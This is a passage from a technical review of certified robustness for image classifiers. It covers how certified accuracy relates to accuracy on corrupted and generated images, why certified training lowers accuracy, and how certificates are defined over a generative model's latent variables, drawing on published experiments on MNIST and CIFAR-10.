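A result measured at one strength of a corruption may not hold at others. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that one network's advantage over another can disappear when the same kind of shift becomes only slightly stronger.

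### Problems with the ratio

The measure that Mao and colleagues use is

$$r = \frac{\text{accuracy on corrupted images}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

The ratio of a network's accuracy on corrupted images to its accuracy on plain ones describes how much of its accuracy the network keeps, regardless of how accurate it was to begin with. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) uses a similar ratio. A classifier that always picks the same class out of ten has a perfect ratio of 1, because corruption does not change its answers, but it is right on only about 10% of images.

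The ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy can be seriously misleading for certified networks on photographs. The MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 54.28%, so even with a ratio of 1 it would classify only 54.28% of corrupted photographs correctly. The standard network has a clean accuracy of 91.27%, so it would classify more of them correctly with any ratio above 54.28/91.27, or about 0.595. With a ratio of 0.7, it would classify 63.9% correctly but still look much less robust.

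At the smaller CIFAR-10 radius of 2/255, MTL-IBP has a clean accuracy of 78.82%. Even if it lost no accuracy on corrupted images, the standard network would classify more of them correctly if its ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy were above 0.864. For MNIST at radius 0.3, this threshold is 0.992. Comparing ratios is therefore almost the same as comparing accuracies on MNIST, but not on CIFAR-10. Mao and colleagues' report that certified networks generalise better than standard ones on CIFAR-10-C does not imply that they classify more of the corrupted images correctly.

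Taori and colleagues' effective robustness measure avoids part of this problem. But computing it for a certified network with 54.28% accuracy would require standard networks with equally low accuracy, such as ones trained on fewer images.

### Ranking certified networks

Mao and colleagues also ranked the networks by certified accuracy and by accuracy on corrupted images. They found no strong correlation between the two rankings, though they do not give a coefficient. This is the most direct evidence on whether certified accuracy predicts accuracy on images outside the test set, and it is a reason not to use certified accuracy to choose among these networks.

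The ranking by certified accuracy is itself unstable, so the evidence against any relation at all is weaker. A number called the seed sets the random weights that training starts from, and Mao and colleagues trained each method with three seeds. The table shows certified accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the rank in brackets.

| Training | Main run | Average of three seeds | Standard deviation |
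|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 35.41 (1) | 35.23 (2) | 0.18 |
| SABR | 35.34 (2) | 34.97 (4) | 0.62 |
| IBP | 35.28 (3) | 34.99 (3) | 0.28 |
| TAPS | 35.25 (4) | 34.89 (5) | 0.40 |
| STAPS | 35.11 (5) | 35.32 (1) | 0.25 |
| CROWN-IBP | 32.59 (6) | 32.49 (6) | 0.18 |

STAPS moves from fifth place to first. Apart from CROWN-IBP's position, the order is mostly due to chance, as it is on MNIST at radius 0.3, so it is unlikely to correlate strongly with any other measure. A fairer test would compare networks with similar clean accuracies but certified accuracies that differ by much more than one percentage point.

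### Certificates for corrupted photographs

A certificate can also be computed for the corrupted image itself. Sun, Mehra and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10-C with randomized smoothing in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021). They tested three ways of training smoothed classifiers and measured the average certified radius, counting the radius as zero whenever the classifier was wrong.

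The average certified radius held up fairly well under noise, pixelation and JPEG compression, which change fine detail. It fell sharply under fog, frost, snow and changes in brightness or contrast, which alter large areas smoothly. The drop reached about 54% at the highest severity. Sun and colleagues argue that the images' difficulty alone does not explain this, because other networks without certificates still classified them well.

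Waves of equal Euclidean size were added to the test photographs to check that the pattern was not specific to CIFAR-10-C. Fine waves did little damage, but the average radius was always below 0.3 for broad and medium waves.

These classifiers were trained on images with random noise, so their tolerance of fine detail is unsurprising. Their weakness on brightness and contrast matches what Mao and colleagues found for networks trained with interval bounds, although the two groups used different certificates and measures. Sun and colleagues' results can't be converted into accuracies, because a halved average radius could mean that the classifier is wrong on half of the images it used to get right, or that it is still right on all of them but with half the radius.

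### Random seeds and a second test set

Certified accuracy may not predict much about generated images if it does not carry over from one set of real images to another. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, examined this with ten small ResNets for MNIST and ten for photographs of the surface of Mars, which the networks classified by whether they showed frost. Within each group, the networks differed only in the random seed. Each network was trained until it reached 99.4% test accuracy on the digits or 84% on the Mars images.

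A verifier then ran for up to five minutes on each of the first 100 test images. At radius 0.007, it certified 54.3% of the digits on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across seeds. The standard deviation of clean accuracy was only 0.057 points. For the Mars images, the standard deviation of the certified share was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the radius.

Le and Cao split the 100 images in half and checked whether networks with many certificates on one half also had many on the other.

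| Images | Radii | Correlation between the halves |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.006 to 0.008 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Mars photographs | 0.0003 to 0.0009 | 0.31 to 0.83 |

The researchers conclude that a network with a lucky seed may lose its advantage on a second test set. For the Mars images, the small samples could explain much of this loss. If a network has certificates for about 62% of images, chance alone can give its score on 50 images a standard deviation of up to seven points. At the radius with the lowest correlation, the ten networks' scores on all 100 images had a standard deviation of only 5.9 points. The digit networks' scores differed so much that chance hardly affected their ranking.

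Ten networks are also too few to measure a moderate correlation precisely. For a measured value of 0.31, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.8. The correlations measured on digits are high enough that the true correlation there must be strong.

Le and Cao's networks had ordinary rather than certified training, which matters more when their results are applied to certified classifiers. They compare their standard deviations with the improvements reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, which were at most 9.85 points, and call such improvements unconvincing. But in the experiments of Mao and colleagues, the standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.7 points for certifiably trained networks, and between 0.05 and 0.21 on MNIST at radius 0.3. Their MNIST radii were also about 40 times larger than those Le and Cao used for digits. Certified training apparently removes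 most of the variation that Le and Cao found.

A certifiably trained network's certified accuracy should therefore be similar on new test images from the same source. The ranking of two networks trained with different seeds probably won't hold, because their certified accuracies differ by no more than the sampling error on 10,000 images. Neither conclusion extends to images from a different source, since both of Le and Cao's halves come from the same test set.

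Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, but under the paper's definition, a wrong answer can also have a certificate. This makes almost no difference at 99.4% accuracy, but about one answer in six is wrong on the Mars images, so some of the certificates there may belong to wrong answers.

The ten digit networks would make a good test of whether certificates provide information beyond clean accuracy. Their clean accuracies are nearly identical, but the share of digits with certificates differs by up to 83 percentage points. If the networks with more certificates also did better on plain samples from a digit generator, clean accuracy could not explain the difference. Le and Cao did not run this test. Because the radii are tiny, even a clear result might not apply to networks certified at 0.1 or 0.3.

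## Why training for certificates can cost accuracy on new inputs

Certified training lowers clean accuracy, and whatever causes that loss should cause a similar one on plain samples. The effect on searched inputs is harder to predict. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why robust training lowers accuracy, but they tested most of these on real test images, and rarely on certified networks and generated images together. The implications for generated inputs are therefore mostly inferences.

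### Penalties on large weights and active neurons

Training on interval bounds can lower the loss by narrowing the bounds, without making the network better at recognising images. Smaller weights narrow the bounds, and so does switching neurons off. A ReLU neuron whose input lies between −3 and −1 throughout the perturbation ball always outputs zero and adds no width to the next layer, whereas one whose input lies between 1 and 3 passes on the whole range.

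Mao and colleagues counted how many neurons are active (have a positive output) when a network receives an unmodified image. In the standard MNIST network, 42.99% are active. At radius 0.1, the TAPS and MTL-IBP networks have fewer active neurons than the IBP network, but higher clean and certified accuracy. At radius 0.3, where it is hard to keep clean accuracy high with IBP, TAPS and MTL-IBP keep more neurons active. On CIFAR-10 at the larger radius, no certified method keeps more neurons active, although adversarial training does. Inactive neurons therefore seem to be a problem only when the task needs those neurons, though earlier researchers had assumed they were harmful.

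A second measure, propagation tightness, compares the exact range of the outputs with the interval bound, after replacing the network near the image with a linear function:

$$\text{tightness} = \frac{\text{half-width of the exact range}}{\text{half-width of the interval bound}}$$

Suppose two neurons compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the output adds them to give 2x₁. If each pixel can change by 0.1, the output can change by 0.2. Interval bounds allow each neuron to change by 0.2 and the output by 0.4, so the tightness, the true change divided by the bound, is 0.5. Tightness reaches 1 only if a pixel's effects along different paths never cancel, which rules out many combinations of weights. High tightness therefore suggests that training has restricted the network heavily.

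Mao and colleagues found that at the smaller radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, lower tightness always accompanied higher certified accuracy, and the best networks had a tightness close to zero. At the larger radii, tightness was much higher and its relation to certified accuracy was unclear. Relaxing the penalty too far at these larger radii can reduce certified accuracy.

The newer losses relax the penalty by applying interval bounds to a smaller box or only part of the network, or by giving them a small weight. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR also shrinks the range after every ReLU, and MTL-IBP runs its attack over a larger ball than the one used for certification. On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, clean accuracy is 47.96% for the standard network, 46.78% with adversarial training, 35.97% with MTL-IBP and 26.77% with IBP. MTL-IBP therefore recovers about nine of the 21 points that IBP loses.

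If the penalty removes useful features, it should cause errors on both plain samples and searched inputs. In *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2023) provide some evidence that it removes such features. They took the ranges that a verifier computes for the neurons just before the final layer, removed as many neurons as they could without breaking the proof, and examined what the rest respond to. Proofs for standard networks relied on spurious features, which have no meaningful connection to the class. Proofs for networks trained with CROWN-IBP used no spurious features but also lacked some meaningful ones. Networks that combined adversarial and certified training kept more of the meaningful features.

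Losing spurious features could even improve accuracy on generated inputs where those features no longer match the class. However, a network may classify an image using features that the proof does not require, so these results do not directly show which features the network has lost.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

In practice, tighter bounds often produce worse networks, even though loose bounds cause these penalties. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same small MNIST network at radius 0.3 with five relaxations. They measured each relaxation's tightness separately, by how well it certifies a standard network over a range of radii, so a higher number means a tighter relaxation.

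| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | Yes | Yes | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Yes | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP bounds | 2.15 | No | No | 75.4% |
| DeepZ, equivalent to Wong and Kolter's | 3.00 | Yes | No | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | No | 70.2% |

Given the same weights, a strictly tighter relaxation certifies every image that a looser one does, so its best possible network is at least as good. Tightness itself therefore cannot be the problem. But training finds weights by following the slope of the loss, and Jovanović and colleagues identify two properties of relaxations that can make the slope misleading.

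The first is a lack of continuity. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and training adjusts w. When a neuron's input can be positive or negative, CROWN uses either zero or the input itself as a lower bound on the neuron's output, depending on whether the input's range extends further below or above zero. For w ≤ 0 it uses zero, so the bound on the network's output is 1. For w just above 0 it uses the input, which can be as low as w − 1, so the bound on the network's output is only w. The bound drops from 1 to nearly 0 as w rises past zero, although the network hardly changes. At w = 0.01, lowering w by 0.02 would raise the bound from 0.01 to 1, but following the slope there to raise the bound would increase w.

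The second property, sensitivity, is how complicated the bound is as a function of a step in the first layer's weights. With intervals, the bound is piecewise linear. With DeepZ and CROWN, each ReLU introduces the fraction u/(u − l), whose numerator and denominator both depend on the weights, and later layers combine these fractions. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the bound can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. Such a function can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

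Jovanović and colleagues also deliberately loosened the interval bounds. One version did this smoothly, while the others had jumps but were strictly tighter than the smooth one. At one setting, certified accuracy was 80.0% for the smooth version, 81.8% for the version with the fewest jumps and 57.0% for the version with the most. This is good evidence that the harm from jumps can outweigh the benefit of tighter bounds. The tight relaxations were hard to repair because improving one property usually made another worse, and none of the repaired versions beat plain intervals.

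Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, instead changed how training uses the bounds. They replace the loss at the current weights with its average over slightly altered weights:

$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta' \sim \mathcal{N}(\theta,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\theta')\big]$$

The averaged loss is provably continuous and has a slope everywhere, provided the original loss does not grow too fast. In the example, averaging over noise with σ = 0.1 turns the drop at zero into a steep slope, and at w = 0.01 following this slope correctly lowers w. In one test, noise with σ = 0.00005 removed a bad local minimum, but ten times as much noise made the loss almost flat.

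The next table gives certified accuracies, in percent, for ordinary training and for two methods that estimate the averaged loss, PGPE and RGS. RGS needs gradients, unlike PGPE, but is up to 40 times faster. DeepPoly is mathematically identical to CROWN.

| Relaxation | Ordinary training | PGPE | RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.23 | 87.02 | 90.46 |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76 | 90.23 | 90.71 |
| DeepPoly | 90.04 | 91.53 | 91.88 |

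With smoothing, the tightest relaxation produces the best network, as would be expected if the shape of the loss was the obstacle. But that network beats one trained with ordinary IBP by less than one percentage point, and in 2025 Mao and colleagues still considered intervals the most effective basis for training.

The paradox explains why certified training has kept using loose bounds and the accompanying penalties that reduce clean accuracy. It does not alone predict errors on either kind of generated input.

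### Certified training compared with adversarial training

Part of the accuracy loss might come from robust training in general rather than from training for certificates. To test this, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, compared adversarial training with four certified methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. They measured empirical robust accuracy with a strong set of attacks. The table shows one of the strongest certified methods in each setting. All figures are percentages, and "fast IBP" is a more efficient version of IBP.

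| Test set, norm and radius | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: robust | Certified method | Certified: clean | Certified: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, maximum, 0.1 | 99.2 | 97.9 | Fast IBP | 99.1 | 98.3 |
| MNIST, maximum, 0.3 | 99.2 | 90.5 | Fast IBP | 98.5 | 94.2 |
| MNIST, maximum, 0.4 | 99.2 | 67.9 | Fast IBP | 97.6 | 89.6 |
| MNIST, Euclidean, 0.75 | 99.4 | 96.5 | Wong and Kolter's | 97.0 | 90.0 |
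| CIFAR-10, maximum, 4/255 | 81 | 49.4 | Fast IBP | 55 | 41.5 |
| CIFAR-10, maximum, 8/255 | 76 | 30.2 | Fast IBP | 46 | 32.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean, 36/255 | about 85 | 70.2 | Wong and Kolter's | 60 | 55.3 |

In most settings, certified training loses both clean and robust accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, the gaps reach 35 points for clean accuracy and 20 for robust accuracy. The main exception is MNIST under the maximum norm, where certified training gives higher robust accuracy at every radius tested, and by a wide margin at the largest. It also gives slightly higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, but its clean accuracy there is 30 points lower.

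Newer certified training methods are closer to ordinary adversarial training in robust accuracy, whether they are ahead or behind. In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, the best certified network is less than one percentage point ahead on MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.3, and MTL-IBP is less than five points behind on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues attribute the gap to unstable neurons, whose input can be either positive or negative within the ball. The more unstable neurons there are, the looser the bounds. They looked for conditions that increase both the number of unstable neurons and the gap, partly using an artificial task in which a network must distinguish points on a small sphere from points on a larger sphere around it.

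- A larger radius widened the gap on both the spheres and CIFAR-10.
- Moving the two spheres closer together widened it to about 30 points for clean accuracy and 35 for robust accuracy.
- Allowing changes in more directions, so that some pointed more directly at the other class, widened it to 25 and 45 points on the spheres.

The number of unstable neurons rose in each case. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot change this number alone, so they have shown only a correlation. Their results also show that the paradox does not hold in every setting. Wong and Kolter's relaxation, the tightest tested, did best under the Euclidean norm on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and under the maximum norm on CIFAR-10 at small radii.

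Because certified training lowers clean accuracy, it should lead to more errors on samples generated without a search, especially photographs. Robust accuracy is a weaker guide to errors on inputs found by search, since it covers only small changes to test images. It could matter when the search adds pixel noise, and certified training might then help on digits. But Song and colleagues' transfer test gives little support for this, because Wong and Kolter's network did worst on the images with added noise.

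### When the ball contains another class

Every certificate assumes that changes within the radius do not change the true class. Where this is false, a certified network must give the same answer for two images that people label differently, so it gets at least one of them wrong. The third premise of the c − h bound then fails as well.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a classifier that first turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and the rest black. MNIST digits are nearly black and white already, so this step reduces accuracy only slightly, and it makes the classifier robust to most changes below 0.5. But it also erases faint strokes, so an image that people read as a four can become identical to an image of a one.

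In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for such images for real networks. They started with a test digit and found a training digit of another class that resembled it after a small rotation, shift or change of size. They then changed each pixel value in the test digit towards the other digit, by no more than the radius. They made 100 images this way at each of two radii, and one member of the group also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of them chose the same new digit.

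| Radius | Automated changes | Changes by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The 21% may be too high. Jacobsen and colleagues also list 21% for the same kind of changes, but only 14 of their 100 digits met the 70% threshold. Even so, a radius of 0.3 is large enough to change what some digits show.

Tramèr and colleagues tested a certified network, which Jacobsen and colleagues had not done. It was trained with CROWN-IBP and had a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. The network kept the original label for 96 of the 100 automatically altered images at that radius, but its labels matched people's on 63% of them (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the images altered by hand, the match was 12%. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even for altered images that people labeled differently.

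A standard network would also make some of these errors. On the 37 automatically generated images whose label had changed, a standard ResNet gave the new label for 51%. The certified network departed from the original label on only four images in total, so it was right on at most four of the 37, or 11%. Five other networks built to resist small changes scored between 8% and 27%. The evidence is weaker at radius 0.3, where the standard network scored 33% and an adversarially trained one 0%, a difference of about seven images. In the 2019 study, the standard network also scored 0%.

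The loss of accuracy extends to changes larger than the training radius. Tramèr and colleagues found that networks adversarially trained with a larger radius matched people's labels less often. Even a network trained with a radius of 0.1 did worse on these images than a standard one.

Such networks still do well on ordinary test digits. Tramèr and colleagues explain this by features that predict the class in the dataset but do not define it. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an eight in MNIST, and changes of up to 0.4 barely affect that number. A network that relies on this feature can be accurate and certified, yet might misclassify an eight written with a thin pen. Training on rotated and shifted digits made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained for large radii still did worse than a standard network.

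This mechanism should mainly cause errors on inputs found by search, especially those made by adding or removing faint strokes. Unsearched samples from a generator trained on MNIST should mostly share the dataset's regularities, so a network could rely on those regularities without losing accuracy. A generator that produces other styles of handwriting might expose the problem without any search.

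For photographs, changes within the usual radii are probably too small to alter the correct label often. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can mislead people about CIFAR-10 images, but that is about three times the larger of the usual radii.

### Errors along natural variation

Certificates might also protect against the wrong kind of change. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) assume that natural images form a thin surface, called a manifold, within the space of all possible images. Moving along the manifold changes features such as a digit's slant or thickness, while moving off it adds patterns that no real digit has.

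To test this, they needed images whose manifold they knew exactly, so they took the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts and shifted, rotated and stretched them at random. They also used real datasets of characters, clothing and faces, approximating the manifold with a generative model for each class. Ordinary attacks moved the letter images almost perpendicular to their manifold, so the point on the manifold closest to an attacked image was usually the original image.

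They then searched along the manifold by changing the latent vector, and trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. These searches succeeded less often against networks with fewer test errors, while the success of ordinary attacks hardly depended on test error. Stutz and colleagues conclude that errors on the manifold are failures to generalise. They think adversarial training reduces accuracy because the network must learn to handle noise patterns as well as the task. Adversarial training needed 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the accuracy of ordinary training.

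They did not test certified networks, but the argument should apply even more strongly to such networks. The generative models use ten latent numbers, while a certified ball around a character has 784 dimensions, so almost everything a certificate covers lies off the manifold. If the argument is right, accuracy on both plain samples and inputs found by searching a generator should follow clean accuracy, regardless of the certificates. This matches Song and colleagues' results without added noise, where the five networks ranked in the same order as on clean digits.

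The evidence is strongest for letters and handwritten characters. For clothing, the link between test error and resistance to the search was weaker, which Stutz and colleagues attribute to their generative models. Many of the generated faces were unrealistic.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, argue that on-manifold attacks deserve separate attention. They trained networks against pixel attacks, attacks on a generator's latent vector, or both. The table gives accuracy in percent.

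| Images | Training | Clean | Pixel attack | Generator attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 98.82 | 3.92 | 10.74 |
| MNIST | Against pixel attacks | 98.73 | 95.51 | 15.53 |
| MNIST | Against generator attacks | 98.63 | 2.11 | 96.78 |
| MNIST | Against both | 98.45 | 95.70 | 96.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 91.80 | 5.39 | 3.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | Against pixel attacks | 80.72 | 50.18 | 8.51 |
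| CIFAR-10 | Against generator attacks | 78.93 | 3.21 | 26.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | Against both | 79.21 | 49.77 | 28.54 |

The four MNIST networks have nearly the same clean accuracy, but their accuracy under the generator attack ranges from 11% to 97%. Something besides clean accuracy must therefore affect accuracy on inputs found by search. However, the networks with high scores had trained on images from such attacks, so they may have learned the generator's peculiarities. Xiao and colleagues also assume that the generator preserves the class, which is risky for images found by search.

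The two attacks also differ in size, so their success rates can't be used to judge which kind of change is more dangerous. A second experiment on CIFAR-10 limited both kinds to the same Euclidean size. A standard network's accuracy was 12% under changes confined to the 500 directions in which the training photographs vary most, and 22% under changes confined to the 500 directions in which they vary least. The result for an adversarially trained network is hard to use because the figures, as assigned in the text, contradict the text's own conclusion.

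Stutz and colleagues found that training on the manifold improves clean accuracy, but in Xiao and colleagues' experiments it raised clean accuracy on ImageNet from 74.72% to 78.10% and lowered it on CIFAR-10 by 13 points. Training against pixel attacks, the closest of these methods to certified training, improved accuracy under the generator attack by only about five points on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-10 clean accuracy fell by 11 points.

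## Certificates for changes made by a generative model

A pixel certificate covers all faint noise, but not a digit written slightly further to the left. Some researchers therefore train a generative model to make the changes they care about, then use a verifier to prove that the classifier gives the same correct answer for every image the model can produce within a stated range.

The method joins two networks. A generator g takes an image x and a short list of latent variables z, and outputs a changed version of x, which goes straight into the classifier. Together they form one longer network, so the verifier can bound its margins over a range of latent variables instead of a range of pixel values. The certificate requires

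$$m_j\big(g(z,x)\big) > 0 \quad \text{for every class } j \ne y \text{ and every } z \text{ with } \|z\| \le r$$

where y is the correct class and r is the latent radius.

### A worked example with two latent variables

Suppose that an image has three pixels. A stroke can appear in the first or the second pixel, and the third is background. The generator has two latent variables, each between 0 and 0.2:

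$$g(z_1, z_2) = (1 - 5z_1,\; 5z_1,\; z_2)$$

Raising z₁ from 0 to 0.2 moves the stroke from the first pixel to the second, and raising z₂ brightens the background. The classifier's margin over the only other class is the sum of the first two pixels, minus the third, minus 0.5. For a generated image, this equals 0.5 − z₂, which is at least 0.3, so the certificate covers the whole range. Moving the stroke changes two pixels by 1, the largest change possible, although neither latent variable changes by more than 0.2.

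No pixel certificate could reach that far, because changing the pixels of the image (1, 0, 0) by at most 0.25 each can produce (0.75, 0, 0.25), where the margin is zero. The latent certificate reaches further because it excludes most of the images in between, such as one with no stroke.

The verifier has to track how the pixels depend on one another. If it bounds each pixel separately, the first two can both be 0 while the third is 0.2, which gives a margin of −0.7 and no certificate.

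How much a given latent radius changes the pixels depends on the generator. If the generator multiplied z₁ by 10 instead of 5, the stroke would finish moving at z₁ = 0.1, so a range half as wide would cover the same movement.

### Paths between two images

*Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) certifies a network that detects 40 attributes, such as baldness, on images generated between a photograph of a face and its mirror image. An autoencoder turns the two images into latent vectors, and decoding the points on the straight line between them produces a head that gradually turns. The verifier checks whether the detector's outputs stay correct along the whole line.

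Convex relaxations fail here because the images on such a path do not form a convex set. If a stroke moves from the left of an image through the middle to the right, the average of the first and last images has two faint strokes, which the generator never produces. A convex set that contains both images must also contain this average. Mirman and colleagues tried two precise convex relaxations on digits and could not prove anything with either.

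Their own method tracks the line itself through the network. A linear layer keeps a straight line straight, and a ReLU layer bends it wherever a neuron's input crosses zero, so the output is a chain of straight segments that the verifier can check one by one. The number of segments can grow very large, so the method replaces some runs of short segments with boxes and applies interval bounds to the boxes.

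The method also records what share of the original path each piece or box represents. In a worked example, one ReLU layer turns four pieces into six. The method puts five of these, which make up 60% of the path, into a single box. The whole box lies on the correct side of the boundary between classes, so the classifier is provably correct on at least 60% of the path.

Mirman and colleagues proved that a detector classified 32 of 40 facial attributes correctly throughout one head turn. For another face, they proved this for 30 attributes as a moustache was added. The detector's answer for "no beard" was correct on only 83.5% of the path from the original face to the one with the moustache, but this may not be a detector error, since the generator could have added some beard along with the moustache.

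### Learning the changes from examples

A path needs two end images and covers only one way of getting from one to the other. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, instead learn a set of changes from pairs of images, such as a clear photograph and the same photograph in fog. They train a conditional variational autoencoder, which takes the original image as an extra input and learns to produce the changed one. The learned perturbation set consists of all the images it produces from latent vectors up to a chosen size.

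They want this perturbation set to contain a close approximation of every real change and to give real changes a high probability. They prove that training the autoencoder to a low enough loss achieves both. The main step in proving the first property is an averaging argument. Suppose that the average squared error over random latent vectors is at most e, and that a share 1 − α of these vectors lies inside the chosen radius. If every vector inside had an error above e/(1 − α), the average would exceed e, so at least one vector inside has an error of at most e/(1 − α). The full proof then enlarges the radius, because the latent vectors used in training depend on the changed image, whereas the perturbation set depends only on the original.

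Even with the theorem, some approximation error remains. For corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, it averaged 0.005 on the test set. If this is the mean squared difference per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, a typical value is off by about 0.07, or 18/255, which is more than twice the larger of the usual pixel radii.

### Certificates for learned shifts

In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) connected generators of this kind to small classifiers and ran a verifier on the combined networks. They trained a separate generator for each type of change. The table shows results for classifiers with standard training, as the number of the first 100 correctly classified test images that the verifier certified within 20 minutes per image.

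| Images | Change | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST | Contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST | Blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST | Scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST | Shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |

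Shear slants a digit to one side. The verifier certified 76 of the 100 digits against shear at radius 0.1, but only 4 at radius 0.2. Some of the other 96 may also be safe. Alexander Robey, a member of the team, included these experiments in his thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, which gives the same figures for shear but does not independently confirm them.

On digits, certificates become rare at radius 0.5 for the three changes that move strokes, but not for the three that alter brightness, contrast or sharpness. This does not prove that the classifiers handle brightness better than shear, because each generator has its own latent scale. A radius of 0.2 might mean a strong slant for one generator and a barely visible change in brightness for another.

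Wu and colleagues also measured how the largest radius they could certify depends on the generator. For each classifier, they used two generators with different designs, both trained to make the same change, and averaged the results over 100 images.

| Images and change | Classifier | Generator 1 | Generator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, shear | 1 | 0.157 | 0.118 |
| MNIST, shear | 2 | 0.150 | 0.121 |
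| MNIST, shear | 3 | 0.146 | 0.122 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 1 | 0.287 | 0.194 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 2 | 0.253 | 0.172 |

Switching from generator 1 to generator 2 lowers the certified radius by 16% to 32%, while switching classifiers changes it by at most 12%. The drop may come partly from a difference in scale and partly from generator 2 being harder to verify. Either way, a latent radius is hard to interpret without knowing which generator it was computed for.

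### Changes the generator leaves out

A certificate covers only what the generator can produce. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, give the example of a face-recognition network certified with a generator trained only on closed eyes. An attacker could still fool the network with open eyes. They argue that no verification tool guarantees properties it did not check, and that users can train the generator further on any change that concerns them. This is a fair answer for known gaps, but users cannot train the generator on changes that nobody has thought of.

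A certificate covers even a change the generator has learned only approximately, because the images a generator can produce form a thin surface in pixel space and a real photograph almost never lies exactly on it. The certificate therefore guarantees nothing about the photograph itself, however closely a generated image resembles it. A verifier could close the gap by also allowing a small pixel change to the generator's output. But covering the corrupted photographs of Wong and Kolter might require an allowance well above the radii at which CIFAR-10 networks are usually certified.

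Wu and colleagues accept that the quality of the generator limits the guarantee, and that the theorem's assumptions may not hold in practice. They note that formal verification often has this problem, because engineers verify a description of the world rather than the world itself.

### Changes that alter the label

A latent certificate, like a pixel certificate, assumes that the changes preserve the label. Yuan and colleagues doubt that ordinary latent paths ensure this, noting that a path between two views of a face may change the person's gender along the way, and that a path from an image to a copy rotated by 30 degrees may pass through a rotation of 90 degrees. Riccio and Tonella found that a latent search turned most house numbers into other digits, which suggests that the problem is real, though that search was designed to find errors.

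Yuan and colleagues propose that moving in one of the generator's latent directions should change only one trait, and should change it gradually. To separate the traits, they calculate how small changes in the latent variables affect the image, then pick perpendicular directions that account for the visible effects. To make the changes gradual, they add a training term that keeps images close together when their latent vectors are close.

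They tested the second requirement by sampling points between images that differed by a known rotation, shift, shear or resizing. Every sampled image stayed within the intended range. This is good evidence for simple geometric changes, which they could measure by drawing a rectangle around the object, but they had no comparable measurement for changes in weather or facial expression. Their argument that the requirements make the certified set exact is also weaker than it looks, since a rotation can change gradually and still pass through 90 degrees before reaching 30.

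Wu and colleagues instead rely on people to decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. When verification fails, the verifier can return an image that the classifier gets wrong for someone to inspect. But a successful proof returns no image, so if the generator turns a four into a nine and the classifier still answers "four", nobody has a reason to look. To catch such errors, people would also have to inspect samples from the certified range.

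### Bounds through two networks

The generator's extra layers loosen the bounds further. The generator also usually ends with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that keeps each pixel value between 0 and 1, but most verifiers handle only functions made of straight pieces.

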